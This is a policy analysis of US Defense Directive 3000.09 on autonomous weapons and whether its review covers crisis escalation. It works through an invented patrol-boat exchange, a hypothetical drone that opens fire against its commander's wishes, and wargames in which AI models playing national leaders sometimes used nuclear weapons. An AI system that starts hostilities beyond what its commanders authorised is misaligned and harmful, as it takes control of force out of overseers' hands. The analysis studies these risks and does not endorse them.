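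The board, an official advisory body, thought AI might worsen the old problem of unintended escalation, because poorly understood systems could engage an adversary's systems in very little time. It warned of "unintended engagements leading to international instability" and gave a flash war as an example. The board had thus connected unintended engagements, the directive's central term, with escalation more than three years before the department reissued the directive.

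In a footnote, the board also considered whether the department should make AI systems that people can switch off completely, since one AI system fighting another might produce something like a flash crash. It did not recommend this because the military already uses weapons that it can't recall after a certain point, and the board thought a higher standard for AI could constrain the department.

### The case for implied coverage

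The directive arguably covers escalation without needing to use the word, because every safeguard against unintended engagements is also a safeguard against escalation. When a weapon hits a ship or aircraft that nobody meant to attack, the victim's government may retaliate before it learns that the attack was a mistake. The victims of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns were British and American, so neither government had reason to suspect a deliberate attack. The same mistake against a rival's aircraft during a standoff would be much more dangerous.

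Reviewers can also consider political consequences. The directive requires them to verify that a weapon meets a list of criteria, but it doesn't require them to approve every weapon that does. The under secretary for policy could refuse to approve a weapon that works perfectly if its use might start a war.

An unintended engagement can do political harm without leading to further fighting. On 12 June 2026, a week after a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth about the risks that a rapid revision would pose to American troops, allies and partners. According to Senator Gallego's office (2026), one of the letter's six questions was whether the department had assessed efforts by adversaries to cause or exploit autonomous weapons incidents to undermine US basing and overflight rights. For example, an adversary might spoof an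 American drone into hitting a village near an American base, hoping that the host government would close the base. The strike would be an unintended engagement, and a reviewer could count the loss of the base among its potential consequences. But the directive doesn't clearly require reviewers to do so, which may be why Gallego asked.

The argument about mistaken shots is sound but incomplete, because whether a mistake widens a conflict also depends on how both sides respond. Suppose two rival fleets make ten mistaken shots a year and one in twenty leads to a wider clash, which means one clash every two years. If better testing halves the number of mistakes, there will be one clash every four years. But if both fleets also buy faster weapons, and one mistake in five now leads to a clash, there will be one clash every year despite the better testing. The directive's safeguards are designed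 to reduce the number of mistakes and do much less to prevent escalation after one occurs.

### The case against implied coverage

Using a weapon can also escalate a conflict when it hits its intended target. A commander might approve shooting down an unarmed surveillance drone as a limited warning, and the other side might conclude that the Americans are destroying its surveillance before a larger attack. This would be neither a failure nor an unintended engagement, because the weapon worked and the commander chose the target. The Defense Innovation Board thought such misunderstandings might become more common with AI, because an opponent would find it harder to judge a military's capabilities and intentions.

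Two weapons may also trigger each other's responses while each works as designed. The board listed the "emergent effects of tightly coupled systems" separately from accidents and unintended engagements, which suggests that it saw them as a separate cause of instability. A safeguard that checks one weapon at a time can miss this danger because neither weapon is faulty.

Escalation can also build up through many small actions. Jamming a rival's radar for a minute probably has minor consequences, but if the US Navy's ships do it two hundred times in a year, the rival may decide it has to fire on the next ship that does. The directive ties the amount of testing to the potential consequences of "an unintended engagement", in the singular, and does not provide for adding up the effects of many intended engagements.

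The directive's definition of failure could be read to cover escalation, but this would add little. On this reading, a weapon that starts a war has failed to perform "as intended" because nobody intended a war, and the listed causes of failure include "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". But both versions of the directive aim to reduce failures mainly because they could cause unintended engagements, so a failure that leads only to intended engagements falls largely outside that aim.

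The disagreement is largely about whether "unintended" describes the outcome, which would clearly include a war that nobody wanted, or only the targets of force. The second reading is more convincing because the glossary applies the word only to targets. On that reading, the directive covers escalation that starts with a mistaken shot, at least indirectly. Officials may also consider escalation by weapons that work as designed, but nothing in the text requires them to.

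### Two patrol boats

In an invented example, two rival navies patrol disputed waters with armed, uncrewed, autonomous boats. When the boats meet, each reacts to the other's last move, so that one or the other reacts every 2 seconds. Operators on shore need 30 seconds to notice and understand what is happening and intervene. In that time, the boats react 15 times (30 ÷ 2).

The US Navy has programmed its boat cautiously, so that it only ever matches what the other boat has done. The other navy's boat always goes one step further than the American boat's last move. The encounter begins when the other boat turns toward the American one:

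| Step | Other boat | American boat |
|---|---|---|
| Turns toward its opponent | 0 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Speeds up to close the distance | 4 | 6 |
| Aims its fire-control radar | 8 | 10 |
| Jams its opponent's radar | 12 | 14 |
| Fires warning shots | 16 | 18 |
| Fires at the engine | 20 | 22 |
| Fires at the hull | 24 | 26 |

The boats are firing at each other's hulls before either side's operators can intervene. If the American boat also went one step further each time, the exchange would reach the last step in 12 seconds instead of 24.

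Neither boat malfunctions or hits the wrong target. The American boat only takes steps that its opponent has already taken. If the American commander knew about the matching rule and approved it, the other boat was an intended target once it opened fire, so the engagement was not unintended. Even so, an encounter lasting less than half a minute may bring the two governments close to war.

The American boat might never get a senior review, because it seems to fit the same 2023 exemption as the drone that guards an uncrewed ship. An official who wanted a review could argue that the boat isn't operator-supervised, since its operator can't end the exchange before both boats are badly damaged. That argument depends on whether losing two uncrewed boats is an "unacceptable" level of damage.

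If the boat does go to a review, the criteria for the two stages cover nine subjects, five of which come up at both:

| Subject | Stage | Would it catch the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Both | Possibly, if reviewers ask whether 30 seconds is fast enough |
| Limits on time, area and other conditions | Development | Only if someone has set a limit on how far the boat may go |
| Risks to non-targets | Development | No, because each boat fires only at the other |
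| Safety features and protection against tampering and hacking | Both | Only by luck, because nothing in the boat is faulty |
| Testing | Both | Possibly, if the test opponent escalates |
| Training and doctrine | Fielding | Indirectly, if commanders learn to keep the boat away from such encounters |
| Operator's interface | Fielding | No, although a clearer screen might save a few seconds |
| AI principles | Both | Possibly, but only if the boat uses AI |
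| Legal review | Both | Probably not, because each reply may be lawful self-defense |

The criterion on human judgment is easier to meet than it looks. On Horowitz's reading, which the directive allows, the commander exercised judgment by sending out the boat with a known set of rules. The directive also allows a stricter reviewer to object that nobody can judge in advance an exchange that depends on another navy's secret software.

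Testing is most likely to reveal the danger. Testers have to consider adversary actions and analyze unanticipated emergent behavior. A trial against a boat that always goes one step further would expose the problem in under half a minute. But if they used two American boats, each would match the other at the first step indefinitely, and the trial would look like a success. The Defense Innovation Board acknowledged that engineers don't yet have a good understanding of how to model interacting AI systems. It thought that fully testing even the department's own layered systems might be impossible, because they can enter too many states. An opponent's system adds states that American testers can't inspect.

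The criterion on safety features could unintentionally help limit escalation. The directive lists jamming as a cause of failure, so engineers have to plan for what the boat does when the other boat jams its radar. The exchange may end before anyone shoots if they program the boat to hold fire, but it continues if they program the boat to rely on cameras instead.

The AI principles might not apply to the boat, because a matching rule needs only a short table of replies, which may not count as AI. If the boat does use AI, the duty to avoid "unintended consequences" is broad enough to cover an unwanted clash. The ability to deactivate the boat would not help if it relied on a human operator, who would act too late. The board's draft allowed for "automated disengagement", which could have worked like a stock exchange's circuit breaker. The adopted wording still permits an automatic cutoff but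 does not mention one.

The simplest remedy would be for the commander to forbid the boat to go beyond jamming without an operator's approval. The Navy could treat this limit as one of the "operational parameters" that reviewers check before development. The other boat would then keep firing warning shots but go no further, because it always responds one step above what it sees. An opponent with a different rule might sink the American boat while it waited for permission. Losing a boat with no crew could be reasonable if it avoided a war, but the directive doesn't require anyone to consider that choice.

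### What the exclusions leave outside

Both versions exclude autonomous cyber capabilities. The directive covers jamming by the patrol boat because jamming counts as non-kinetic force. It would not cover software on the patrol boat that broke into the other boat's network and shut down its engine, although the other navy might consider the intrusion more hostile than jamming. The directive's cybersecurity rules protect American weapons from hackers and don't govern what American software does to others.

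The exclusion matters because the board considered cyber operations especially risky. It warned that growing reliance on machine learning for offensive operations, and for "hack-backs" against an intruder's systems, increases the danger of unintended escalation. Software can also respond much faster than boats. If two automated programs reacted to each other every 10 milliseconds, they would react 3,000 times in the 30 seconds an operator needs.

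The directive also excludes unarmed platforms. The board's examples were the Sea Hunter and the Orca, two uncrewed Navy vessels for hunting submarines, which needed no senior review because they carried no weapons. Such vessels can still alarm an opponent. If a foreign navy constantly follows every submarine that carries a country's nuclear missiles, that country may fear losing the missiles and so have a reason to use them early in a crisis. The first three steps in the patrol boat example (turning, speeding up and aiming a radar) don't require a weapon either.

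The list of exclusions does not include nuclear weapons, so an autonomous weapon with a nuclear warhead would be subject to the same criteria as one with a conventional warhead. The board noted that separate programs also govern the authorization, safety and reliability of nuclear weapons.

In 2023 the directive added an exclusion for systems that are not weapon systems, which may leave out software that advises commanders. The 2012 version probably didn't cover such software either, because it applied only to weapon systems. Yet both versions include cueing targets to an operator and prioritizing selected targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive therefore covers a program that does this inside a missile launcher, but it may not cover the same program on a server at headquarters.

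Suppose a program at each navy's headquarters monitors the two patrol boats. After the first shots, the American program estimates that the other navy is preparing a larger attack and recommends moving missile batteries to a higher state of readiness. An admiral agrees. The other navy's program detects the change and recommends a similar step, and its admiral agrees too. People approve every order, and any missiles they later fire hit the targets they selected. The American missiles would be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, and the directive might not cover the program that shaped the American admiral's decisions.

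The board said that AI decision aids, planning tools and targeting systems could create "escalation challenges" when they interact with an adversary's systems. Just Security wrote in 2026 that in the Iran war AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon fires. It said autonomy might eventually lie mainly in a network connecting many weapons and platforms, which would be hard to fit into a policy designed for individual weapon systems.

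## What the drafters, officials and critics said about escalation

The directive doesn't mention escalation, but the two people most closely associated with its wording have written about the subject elsewhere. Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 text, described escalation as one possible result of a weapon attacking the wrong target. Horowitz, whose office wrote the 2023 text, has been more concerned with speed, which can make a crisis more dangerous even if every weapon works as intended.

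### Scharre's patrolling drone

Scharre, who led the group that drafted the directive, wrote in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that an autonomous weapon could kill friendly troops or civilians, or cause "unintended escalation in a crisis", if it attacked something its operator did not intend. He noted that the directive calls such an attack an "unintended engagement", and quoted the 2012 definition. He therefore treated escalation as a possible consequence of the unintended engagements the directive was meant to prevent. He wrote this after leaving the Pentagon, a little over three years after the department issued the directive, and it doesn't show what his group discussed in 2012.

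Scharre compared four weapons that attack radars. He assumed that all four could use the same seeker and targeting software, so the differences in risk come from how freely each weapon can act.

| Weapon | Who selects the radar | If the software mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars |
|---|---|---|
| High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile, about 4.5 minutes in flight | Operator | It can hit one wrong target, which has to be in view during the short time the seeker is on |
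| Harpy, over 2.5 hours in flight | The weapon | Each drone can hit one wrong target and has longer to find one; operators may be unable to recall those in the air |
| Hypothetical reusable drone that asks for approval | Operator | The operator can refuse, and an approved missile that goes astray is only one missile |
| Hypothetical reusable drone that doesn't ask, perhaps 8 to 24 hours in flight | The drone | It can go on attacking wrong targets until it runs out of missiles |

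In a crisis, a commander could send a reusable drone on patrol before any fighting has begun, whereas launching a Harpy, which can't come back, amounts to a decision to use force. If the reusable drone is armed and fully autonomous, Scharre wrote, the commander may be delegating "the decision to initiate hostilities itself". He thought countries might avoid such patrols in peacetime but find them attractive when tension was high, because the drone risks no crew, reacts quickly, and can defend itself if an enemy jams its link. It might then attack a legitimate military target when nobody wanted an attack.

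The drone correctly recognized an enemy radar, but its commander did not intend it to be a target yet, so the attack is an unintended engagement under either version of the directive. It is also a failure, because the drone did not perform as intended. If the commander had instead approved a rule allowing the drone to fire on any radar that tracked it, the radar would have been an intended target. The directive therefore better covers a weapon that starts a fight against its commander's wishes than one that follows a badly chosen rule.

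Scharre's measure of risk also works better for accidents than for escalation. He defined a weapon's "damage potential" as the harm it could do before people regained control. This depends on how destructive the weapon is, how quickly it fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long a correction takes. The weapon's surroundings matter too, but his examples are physical, such as pedestrians near a self-driving car. By this measure, a drone with one missile is much safer than a drone with twelve, but during a standoff, one missile fired at a rival's warship could start a war.

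In a 2018 Foreign Policy article, Scharre also warned of flash wars. These can happen without anyone hitting the wrong target, so they don't fit the link he drew in 2016 between escalation and unintended engagements.

### Horowitz on speed and fear

Horowitz gave a seminar in November 2018, more than four years before his office reissued the directive, at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. According to NTI's summary, *Risky Business*, he saw "some risk" in automating early-warning systems further, but potentially a "large risk" to crisis stability from conventional military uses of autonomy. He said that fighting at machine speed can help a country win sooner, but can also make it lose sooner. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* outlines his work on lethal autonomous weapons, which concentrated on how they speed up operations and reduce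 human control over choices on the battlefield.

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green distinguished two kinds of unintended escalation. In accidental escalation, a state takes an escalatory step without meaning to, because of a malfunction, human error or incomplete control over its forces. In inadvertent escalation, a state takes the step deliberately but doesn't know that it is crossing a line that matters to its opponent.

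The directive's language of failures and unintended engagements closely matches accidental escalation but mostly doesn't cover inadvertent escalation. Suppose a commander sends drones to destroy an air-defense radar without knowing that the enemy also uses it to watch for nuclear missiles. The drones destroy the right radar, and the enemy concludes that a nuclear attack is coming. Better testing of the drones would not have helped, because what the commander lacked was information about the enemy's command system.

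The history in the 2019 paper suggests that inadvertent escalation deserves at least as much attention as accidents. Horowitz and colleagues wrote that unintended escalation has happened, but that accidents had raised tensions without leading to escalation. If both statements are right, the known cases were inadvertent. Accidents may not have led to escalation because armed forces have worked so hard to prevent them, so this history isn't a reason to relax the directive's safeguards.

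The 2019 paper also describes how speed could lead to nuclear war even if no weapon fires by mistake. One country's autonomous forces begin to make decisions faster than its rival can, and the rival fears that it could lose a conventional war, or even its nuclear weapons, before its leaders can respond. It may then automate part of its launch procedure, put its nuclear forces on higher alert, let field commanders decide when to fire, or plan to strike first. These changes would leave fewer people and less time to stop a false alarm from causing a launch. The weapons that caused the fear may never have been used, and their test reports may show no faults.

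In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) repeated this argument and set out several replies. Leaders usually want to keep control over escalation, so they have reasons not to give that control to machines. Software that detects an attack sooner could give them more time to think. Nuclear powers already plan for losing a conventional war, so the prospect of losing one quickly might not change their plans much. Militaries also want their weapons to work, which makes them cautious about software they can't fully test.

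The last reply is more convincing about accidents than about inadvertent escalation. A navy has its own reasons to fix a gun that fires at friendly helicopters, but it has much less reason to change a fast, accurate weapon that frightens a rival, because that weapon works very well by the navy's standards.

Horowitz expects the danger to depend mainly on how confident a country is that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. A vulnerable country may think it has to risk using unreliable automation, which a confident one has little reason to do. He also expects the danger to change over time, because people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and only later about as much as it deserves. He considers the first stage the most dangerous, and gives the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as an example of too much trust. The directive addresses that problem by requiring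 training and understandable controls. Horowitz still thinks it is too early to make even a weak claim from evidence about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

### Why the directive speaks of accidents

The public record shows what officials wanted from the 2023 revision, but not why they left escalation out. At the January 2023 press briefing, Horowitz said the department wanted people inside and outside the Pentagon to understand the directive the same way. It also wanted to incorporate the artificial intelligence policies it had adopted since 2012. Breaking Defense's report of the briefing doesn't mention escalation.

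Scharre's more than forty notes on the new text don't either. He observed that the limits on time and area mean the department "cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography". That rule would help to contain a clash, but he didn't present it as a rule about escalation. In praising the criterion on non-targets, he remarked that much of the concern is about weapons attacking the wrong thing. That is the closest either man's comments on the text come to explaining its emphasis, and any fuller explanation is inference.

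One possible explanation is that few people had studied the subject when Scharre's group was writing. As late as 2017, Altmann and Sauer wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that the effect on strategic stability had received "comparably little systematic attention". Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green still called the effect on nuclear stability "understudied" in 2019. This could explain the 2012 text but not the 2023 one, because by then Horowitz had written about the danger himself and the Defense Innovation Board had warned the department about it.

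The revision's limited aims may better explain why it did not require reviewers to assess escalation. Horowitz presented the revision as a clarification, and such a requirement would have given reviewers a new kind of question to answer. But the department added substantive rules in 2023, including the one on modified weapons, so it was willing to go beyond clarification when it saw a need.

Officials may also have thought that a rule for approving individual weapons was the wrong place for crisis strategy. Reviewers assess a design years before anyone knows which crisis it will be used in or what the other side will have. The department has put at least one safeguard against escalation elsewhere. As Horowitz notes, its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. The version of Directive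 3000.09 that the department issued three months later does not contain that phrase.

Horowitz looks to agreements between countries to reduce the risk. One is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department published on 16 February 2023, three weeks after the directive's reissue. Sixty countries have endorsed it, and he says it has begun to create shared norms. He also proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modeled on the Cold War agreement between the US and Soviet navies on incidents at sea. Countries would use it to share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning.

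Under such an agreement, two navies could, for example, tell each other where their uncrewed boats patrol or agree on a distance to keep, which no American approval process can arrange. They would probably not reveal their rules for when a boat fires, since an enemy could exploit them. The agreement would therefore make dangerous encounters rarer without making the boats' behavior much easier to predict.

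The idea that escalation belongs in other policies is only partly convincing. Reviewers can ask whether a weapon fires back automatically, whether commanders can limit its response, and how long an operator needs to stop it, even though they can't predict a crisis. These are design features, and some are hard to change after the department has bought the weapon. The directive also governs how the military uses weapons, not just how it buys them, and it binds the commands that would manage a crisis.

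The focus on accidents also extended beyond the Pentagon. CNA (2018), a research organization that works closely with the US Navy, recommended that the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons concentrate on "mitigation of inadvertent engagements". Its proposed safeguards, like the directive's, start from the danger of striking someone or something by mistake.

### The critics and the case for speed

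Jürgen Altmann, a specialist in military technology, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, raised the problem of speed before most people in the debate did. Both are members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Days before a round of UN talks, they quoted the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon in *Speed Kills* (Altmann and Sauer 2016) and urged governments to "hit the brakes". Their 2017 article used lessons from the Cold War to examine how such weapons might affect peace between states. They complained that the debate in general had concentrated on technical, legal and ethical questions. The complaint also applies to the directive, because most of its criteria concern lawful use and reliable performance.

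The main counterargument is that caution can also be dangerous. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* observes that most writing on AI and war covers risks, such as flash wars, more than the bargaining advantages AI might bring. A country known to have slow weapons may be easier to threaten and, in a crisis, more tempting to attack.

In an invented example, eight missiles appear 80 seconds away from a ship, and each shot the ship fires destroys one. If a person has to approve every shot and needs 16 seconds each time, the ship can fire five times, so three missiles get through. In an automatic mode that fires every 5 seconds, the ship can fire 16 times and stops all eight. An opponent who knows that the Navy has banned the automatic mode can expect a surprise attack to work, so a ban intended to prevent escalation would make an attack more likely.

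The example supports speed in a weapon that shoots down incoming missiles, but not in every weapon. If both countries have fast drones that hunt for missile launchers, each can destroy more of the other's launchers by attacking first, and both know it. Horowitz and colleagues quote the strategist Thomas Schelling's test that the nuclear balance is stable only when neither side, by striking first, can destroy the other's ability to strike back. By that test, the automatic gun adds to stability because it protects a ship that could strike back, while the drones reduce stability.

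The directive's exemptions partly follow the same distinction, since the automatic gun would not need senior approval and the drones would. The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vessels fits less well, because it also covers attacks slow enough for a person to decide how to respond. A criterion on escalation could avoid slowing every weapon down by requiring reviewers to ask whether a weapon's speed makes it safer for either side to wait.

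### Evidence from wargames

In 2020 the research organization RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory study that included a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. In the game, the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to calm a conflict.

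This was a single wargame, so it shows that people can escalate in this way but not how often they would. Players may also take risks that real commanders would not, because nobody dies if they are wrong. The directive does govern armed US systems of the kind the players used.

A commander might switch a ship's guns to automatic to warn a rival not to come closer, but the rival can't see a software setting. Threats of automatic nuclear retaliation have a similar problem, which Horowitz and colleagues compare to a game of chicken in which two drivers race toward each other. A driver who tears out the steering wheel gains an advantage only if the other driver sees it fly out of the window. If the rival doesn't notice the guns' new setting, the commander has made an automatic clash more likely without making the warning any clearer.

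RAND recommended that planners evaluate the potential for escalation from new systems and from new ways of using them. It published the recommendation more than two years before the department reissued the directive, so the department had time to add a question about escalation to the criteria for the senior review.

More recent games have used AI models as players. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe one that they ran with two fictional nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border. Both men work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. They tried three versions, with only a few runs of each:

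| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| Both sides set their own aims | Some nuclear demonstrations, but no war |
| Same, but Red has new tactical nuclear weapons | No war and no demonstrations |
| Red has orders to settle the dispute on its own terms | Nuclear weapons used |

League and Dawson cite Kenneth Payne, who found tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of his simulations. They suspect that the aims written into a game explain more of the escalation than any aggressive tendency in the models. But their game differed from Payne's in two ways: the players in the first two versions had no set aims, and they could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson say they can't tell which difference mattered.

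If the true rate of nuclear use in the first version were 95 percent, the chance of seeing none in three independent runs would be about 1 in 8,000, so something about the new game almost certainly made nuclear use less common. But three runs without nuclear use are also compatible with a true rate of about 60 percent, so they don't show that the models were safe. The researchers propose a few hundred runs with one unchanging model and one scenario, varying the aims and the type of move separately.

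In these games, the models played national leaders choosing a strategy, which the directive mostly doesn't govern. It covers weapons that choose targets, and may not cover even software that advises leaders. The results are also weak evidence about a patrol boat that follows a short table of rules, since the boat doesn't choose a strategy.

Software of this kind worsened a crisis long before language models existed. During the Cold War the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, built a program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and determine when Soviet leaders would have to strike first to prevent the United States from gaining decisive superiority. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched what the leaders already believed, and the program's assessments then reinforced those beliefs. In 1983 Moscow allegedly raised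 the readiness of some of its forces because it feared that a NATO exercise was the start of a nuclear attack.

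## How the directive is revised and who can change it

Directive 3000.09 is an internal order, so the department's leaders can change it by signing a new version. They could add a question about escalation to the senior review without an act of Congress. Deputy secretaries approved both the 2012 and the 2023 versions. Federal agencies usually have to invite public comment before they change a rule, but military functions are exempt.

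As of 5 December 2026, the 2023 directive is the latest published version and, as far as the public record shows, is still in force. President Trump ordered an update that was due on 3 September 2026, but no new text has appeared.

Several people can change the policy or the way it works:

| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| President | Order the defense secretary to rewrite or cancel the directive | Statutes |
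| Secretary or deputy secretary of defense | Issue, amend or cancel it | Statutes and presidential orders |
| Under secretary for policy | Issue guidance on carrying it out, and approve the working group's charter | The directive itself |
| Congress | Pass laws that override it, or demand reports | The president's veto, unless two thirds of both chambers override it |

The 2023 directive leaves many practical questions open, such as how narrowly officials should word an approval, and the under secretary could settle them through guidance without changing the text. The under secretary could also instruct the working group to estimate, for every weapon it considers, how long an operator needs to stop an exchange of fire. That would bring escalation into the review within weeks, though a successor could withdraw the instruction just as quickly.

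Some of the directive's requirements also depend on other documents. The 2023 directive includes the Department of Defense's five AI principles in full but only cites the strategy for implementing them. Officials could change what the directive requires of a weapon by rewriting that strategy, without editing the directive.

### The expiry clause and Change 1

The Department of Defense had to reissue the 2012 directive, cancel it or certify it as current within five years, by 21 November 2017. Certification would have let officials keep the policy unchanged. If the department took none of these steps, the directive would expire on 21 November 2022 and be removed from the department's website.

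On 8 May 2017, six months before the five-year mark, the department published Change 1. This was a set of edits to the existing text, not a replacement for it. The Department of Defense described the edits as "administrative" and said they updated organizational titles and references. The main ones were:

| Subject | 2012 directive | After Change 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against hacking | A 2002 directive on "information assurance" | A 2014 instruction on "cybersecurity" |
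| Non-lethal weapons | A 1996 policy | A 2013 policy |
| Foreign sales and transfers | A temporary memorandum of January 2012 | A 2014 directive |
| Buying weapons | A 2008 instruction | A 2015 instruction |
| Expiry | 21 November 2022, unless someone acted by 2017 | No expiry clause |

The edits did not change the exemptions, the review criteria or the waiver. But they removed the expiry clause, which had set the only date on which the policy would lapse if officials did nothing. The department's summary of the edits doesn't mention this substantive change.

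The deletion probably mattered little at the time, because the department's general rules still limited how long a directive could go without an update. It might have mattered in 2022, when the directive was originally due to expire. The department reissued it on 25 January 2023, 65 days after that date. If the clause had still been there, and Change 1 had not counted as a reissue or a certification, the department would have had no directive on autonomous weapons during those 65 days. Weapons would still have needed legal reviews and tests under other rules, but not the approval of three senior officials.

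### The 2023 reissue

The 2023 directive cancelled and fully replaced the 2012 one, so the department could change the exemptions and the waiver as well as the references. *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* gave three reasons for the update: changes in the department over the previous decade, changes in the world, and the department's own deadlines for updating directives. In the same announcement, Hicks cited "dramatic advances in technology".

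The front page gives an effective date but no expiry date. Under the ten-year rule that Horowitz described to reporters, the next reissue would have been due by January 2033. Officials could have acted sooner, but the schedule did not require them to.

### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump shortened that schedule on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets policy on artificial intelligence for the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Its one sentence on Directive 3000.09 gave the "Secretary of War", the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days to issue an update and ordered annual reviews.

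The sentence names three aims. The yearly review should keep up with the "rapidly evolving capabilities" of AI. The department should be deliberate in adopting AI systems, and those systems should respect the chain of command and "operational authorities". And the directive should be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which has four parts:

| Part | What it calls for | What it could mean for the directive |
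|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" | Fewer or faster approvals |
| Adaptation | Using commercial and open-source AI where it suits the mission | Rules for testing software that the department did not write |
| Assurance | AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with rigorous testing | Stricter tests, and limits on a supplier's access to a weapon |
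| Accountability | No censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, with commanders answerable for this | Probably little, since these rules mostly concern other uses of AI |

The goals of adoption and assurance could conflict when the directive is updated. An official who wanted to drop the senior review before formal development could call it an unnecessary barrier, because the same weapon is reviewed again before fielding. A colleague could answer that the early review is part of assurance, because a design flaw is cheapest to fix on paper. Both could cite the memorandum in support. Its criticism of "undue bureaucracy" under previous administrations suggests that its drafters leaned toward the first view, but that criticism doesn't name the directive. Trump's first administration kept the 2012 review in place and published Change 1.

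The memorandum defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority to accomplish a lawful objective. A weapon that started a fight against its commander's wishes, like the patrolling drone that worried Scharre, would plainly fail to respect that chain. The uncrewed patrol boat that matches its opponent's every move would still respect it, because the boat follows a rule its commander approved, on a mission the commander's superiors approved. An update that added only the aim of respecting the chain of command would therefore not cover cases like the patrol boat, which the definition of "unintended engagement" also leaves out.

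Part of the concern seems to be about suppliers. Under the heading of assurance, the memorandum requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer that could switch off a weapon remotely would be acting from outside the chain of command. The 2023 directive already requires protection against interference by "unauthorized parties", and an update could specify whether these can include a weapon's supplier.

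Some of the memorandum's definitions differ from the directive's language in ways that could matter to testers. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The directive's reliability principle requires new tests before a drone tested against radars at sea is used over a city. A drone that meets the memorandum's definition of robustness should maintain its performance there too. The two demands are compatible, but a program manager in a hurry could treat the robustness definition as a reason to skip the new tests.

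The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which covers preparing for, detecting and recovering from degraded performance or lost data, including malfunctions and enemy attacks. The term appears nowhere else in the public text, so it may be left over from a draft or may belong to the classified annex that the memorandum orders. Like the directive's definition of failure, this definition concerns systems that stop working properly, so it would not cover a clash between two systems that are both working properly.

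The words "escalation", "crisis", "stability", "deterrence" and "nuclear" do not appear in the memorandum's public text. The memorandum often mentions speed, but as something to increase, calling for rapid deployment, rapid experimentation and rapid purchasing of new models. It is referring to how fast the military acquires AI rather than how fast a weapon fires. The two are related because less time for testing reduces the chance of discovering how a fast weapon behaves against another fast weapon.

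Another provision of the memorandum bears more directly on escalation because it rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in 2024, and its "associated guidance". The framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum had barred agencies from using AI to remove a person from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The rescission removes that explicit written prohibition, and it is not public whether the classified annex restores it. The rescission doesn't authorize a machine to launch anything, and the new emphasis on the chain of command weighs against reading it that way.

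The memorandum also gave officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to propose standard methods of testing AI for national security. The updated directive was due a month earlier, so its drafters had to write testing rules before the new methods existed or leave room for them. Yearly reviews would at least let the department add the methods soon afterward.

### An update three months late

On 24 July 2026 Just Security described the update as pending. On 5 December, 93 days after the deadline, no updated directive was publicly available, so the update's definitions, review and treatment of escalation can't yet be compared with those in the 2023 version.

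Missing the deadline leaves the 2023 directive in force, because the memorandum neither cancels nor suspends it while the department works on a new one. The 2012 directive, by contrast, had an expiry clause that would have ended the policy if officials did nothing. No one can sue over the delay because, by its own terms, the memorandum creates no right that a party could enforce against the government. In practice, only the president can hold the defense secretary to the deadline.

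The department may be late, or it may have finished a text that it hasn't released. It cleared both earlier issues for public release, but the memorandum doesn't require it to publish the next one. A secret directive would poorly suit a policy that Horowitz wanted people outside the Pentagon to understand. It would also be hard to use, because the engineers who design weapons for the department mostly work for private companies.

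The order requires a yearly review, which can end with no changes to the text. Any changes could affect weapons already in development. Suppose a drone passes its senior review before formal development in 2027 and is ready for fielding in 2031. Under the old schedule, the same criteria would probably have applied at both stages. With yearly reviews, the department could revise them four times in between. It could add a test for a new kind of deception, or a question about escalation, before the drone entered service. Impatient officials could also use any of those revisions to remove a requirement that the drone could not meet.

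### Senator Gallego's questions

A week after the memorandum, Gallego asked Hegseth for answers by 26 June. He was worried that an update could speed up fielding, shorten testing or reduce commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. He said the 2023 directive has ensured that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographic area, let people end an attack, and resist enemy manipulation.

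His six questions were, in substance:

1. How will the updated directive prevent friendly fire against American troops, whether it comes from a weapon or from the targeting recommendations of decision-support software?
2. Has the department assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access, bases and overflight rights in allied countries?
3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against the danger that a foreign power manipulates a weapon in order to cause friendly fire or civilian harm?
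4. What protects civilians in countries that host American forces?
5. Has the department briefed allies about autonomous weapons that it fields in their territory or moves through it, and how often?
6. Who is responsible for reducing and responding to civilian harm from these systems, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have staff dedicated to it?

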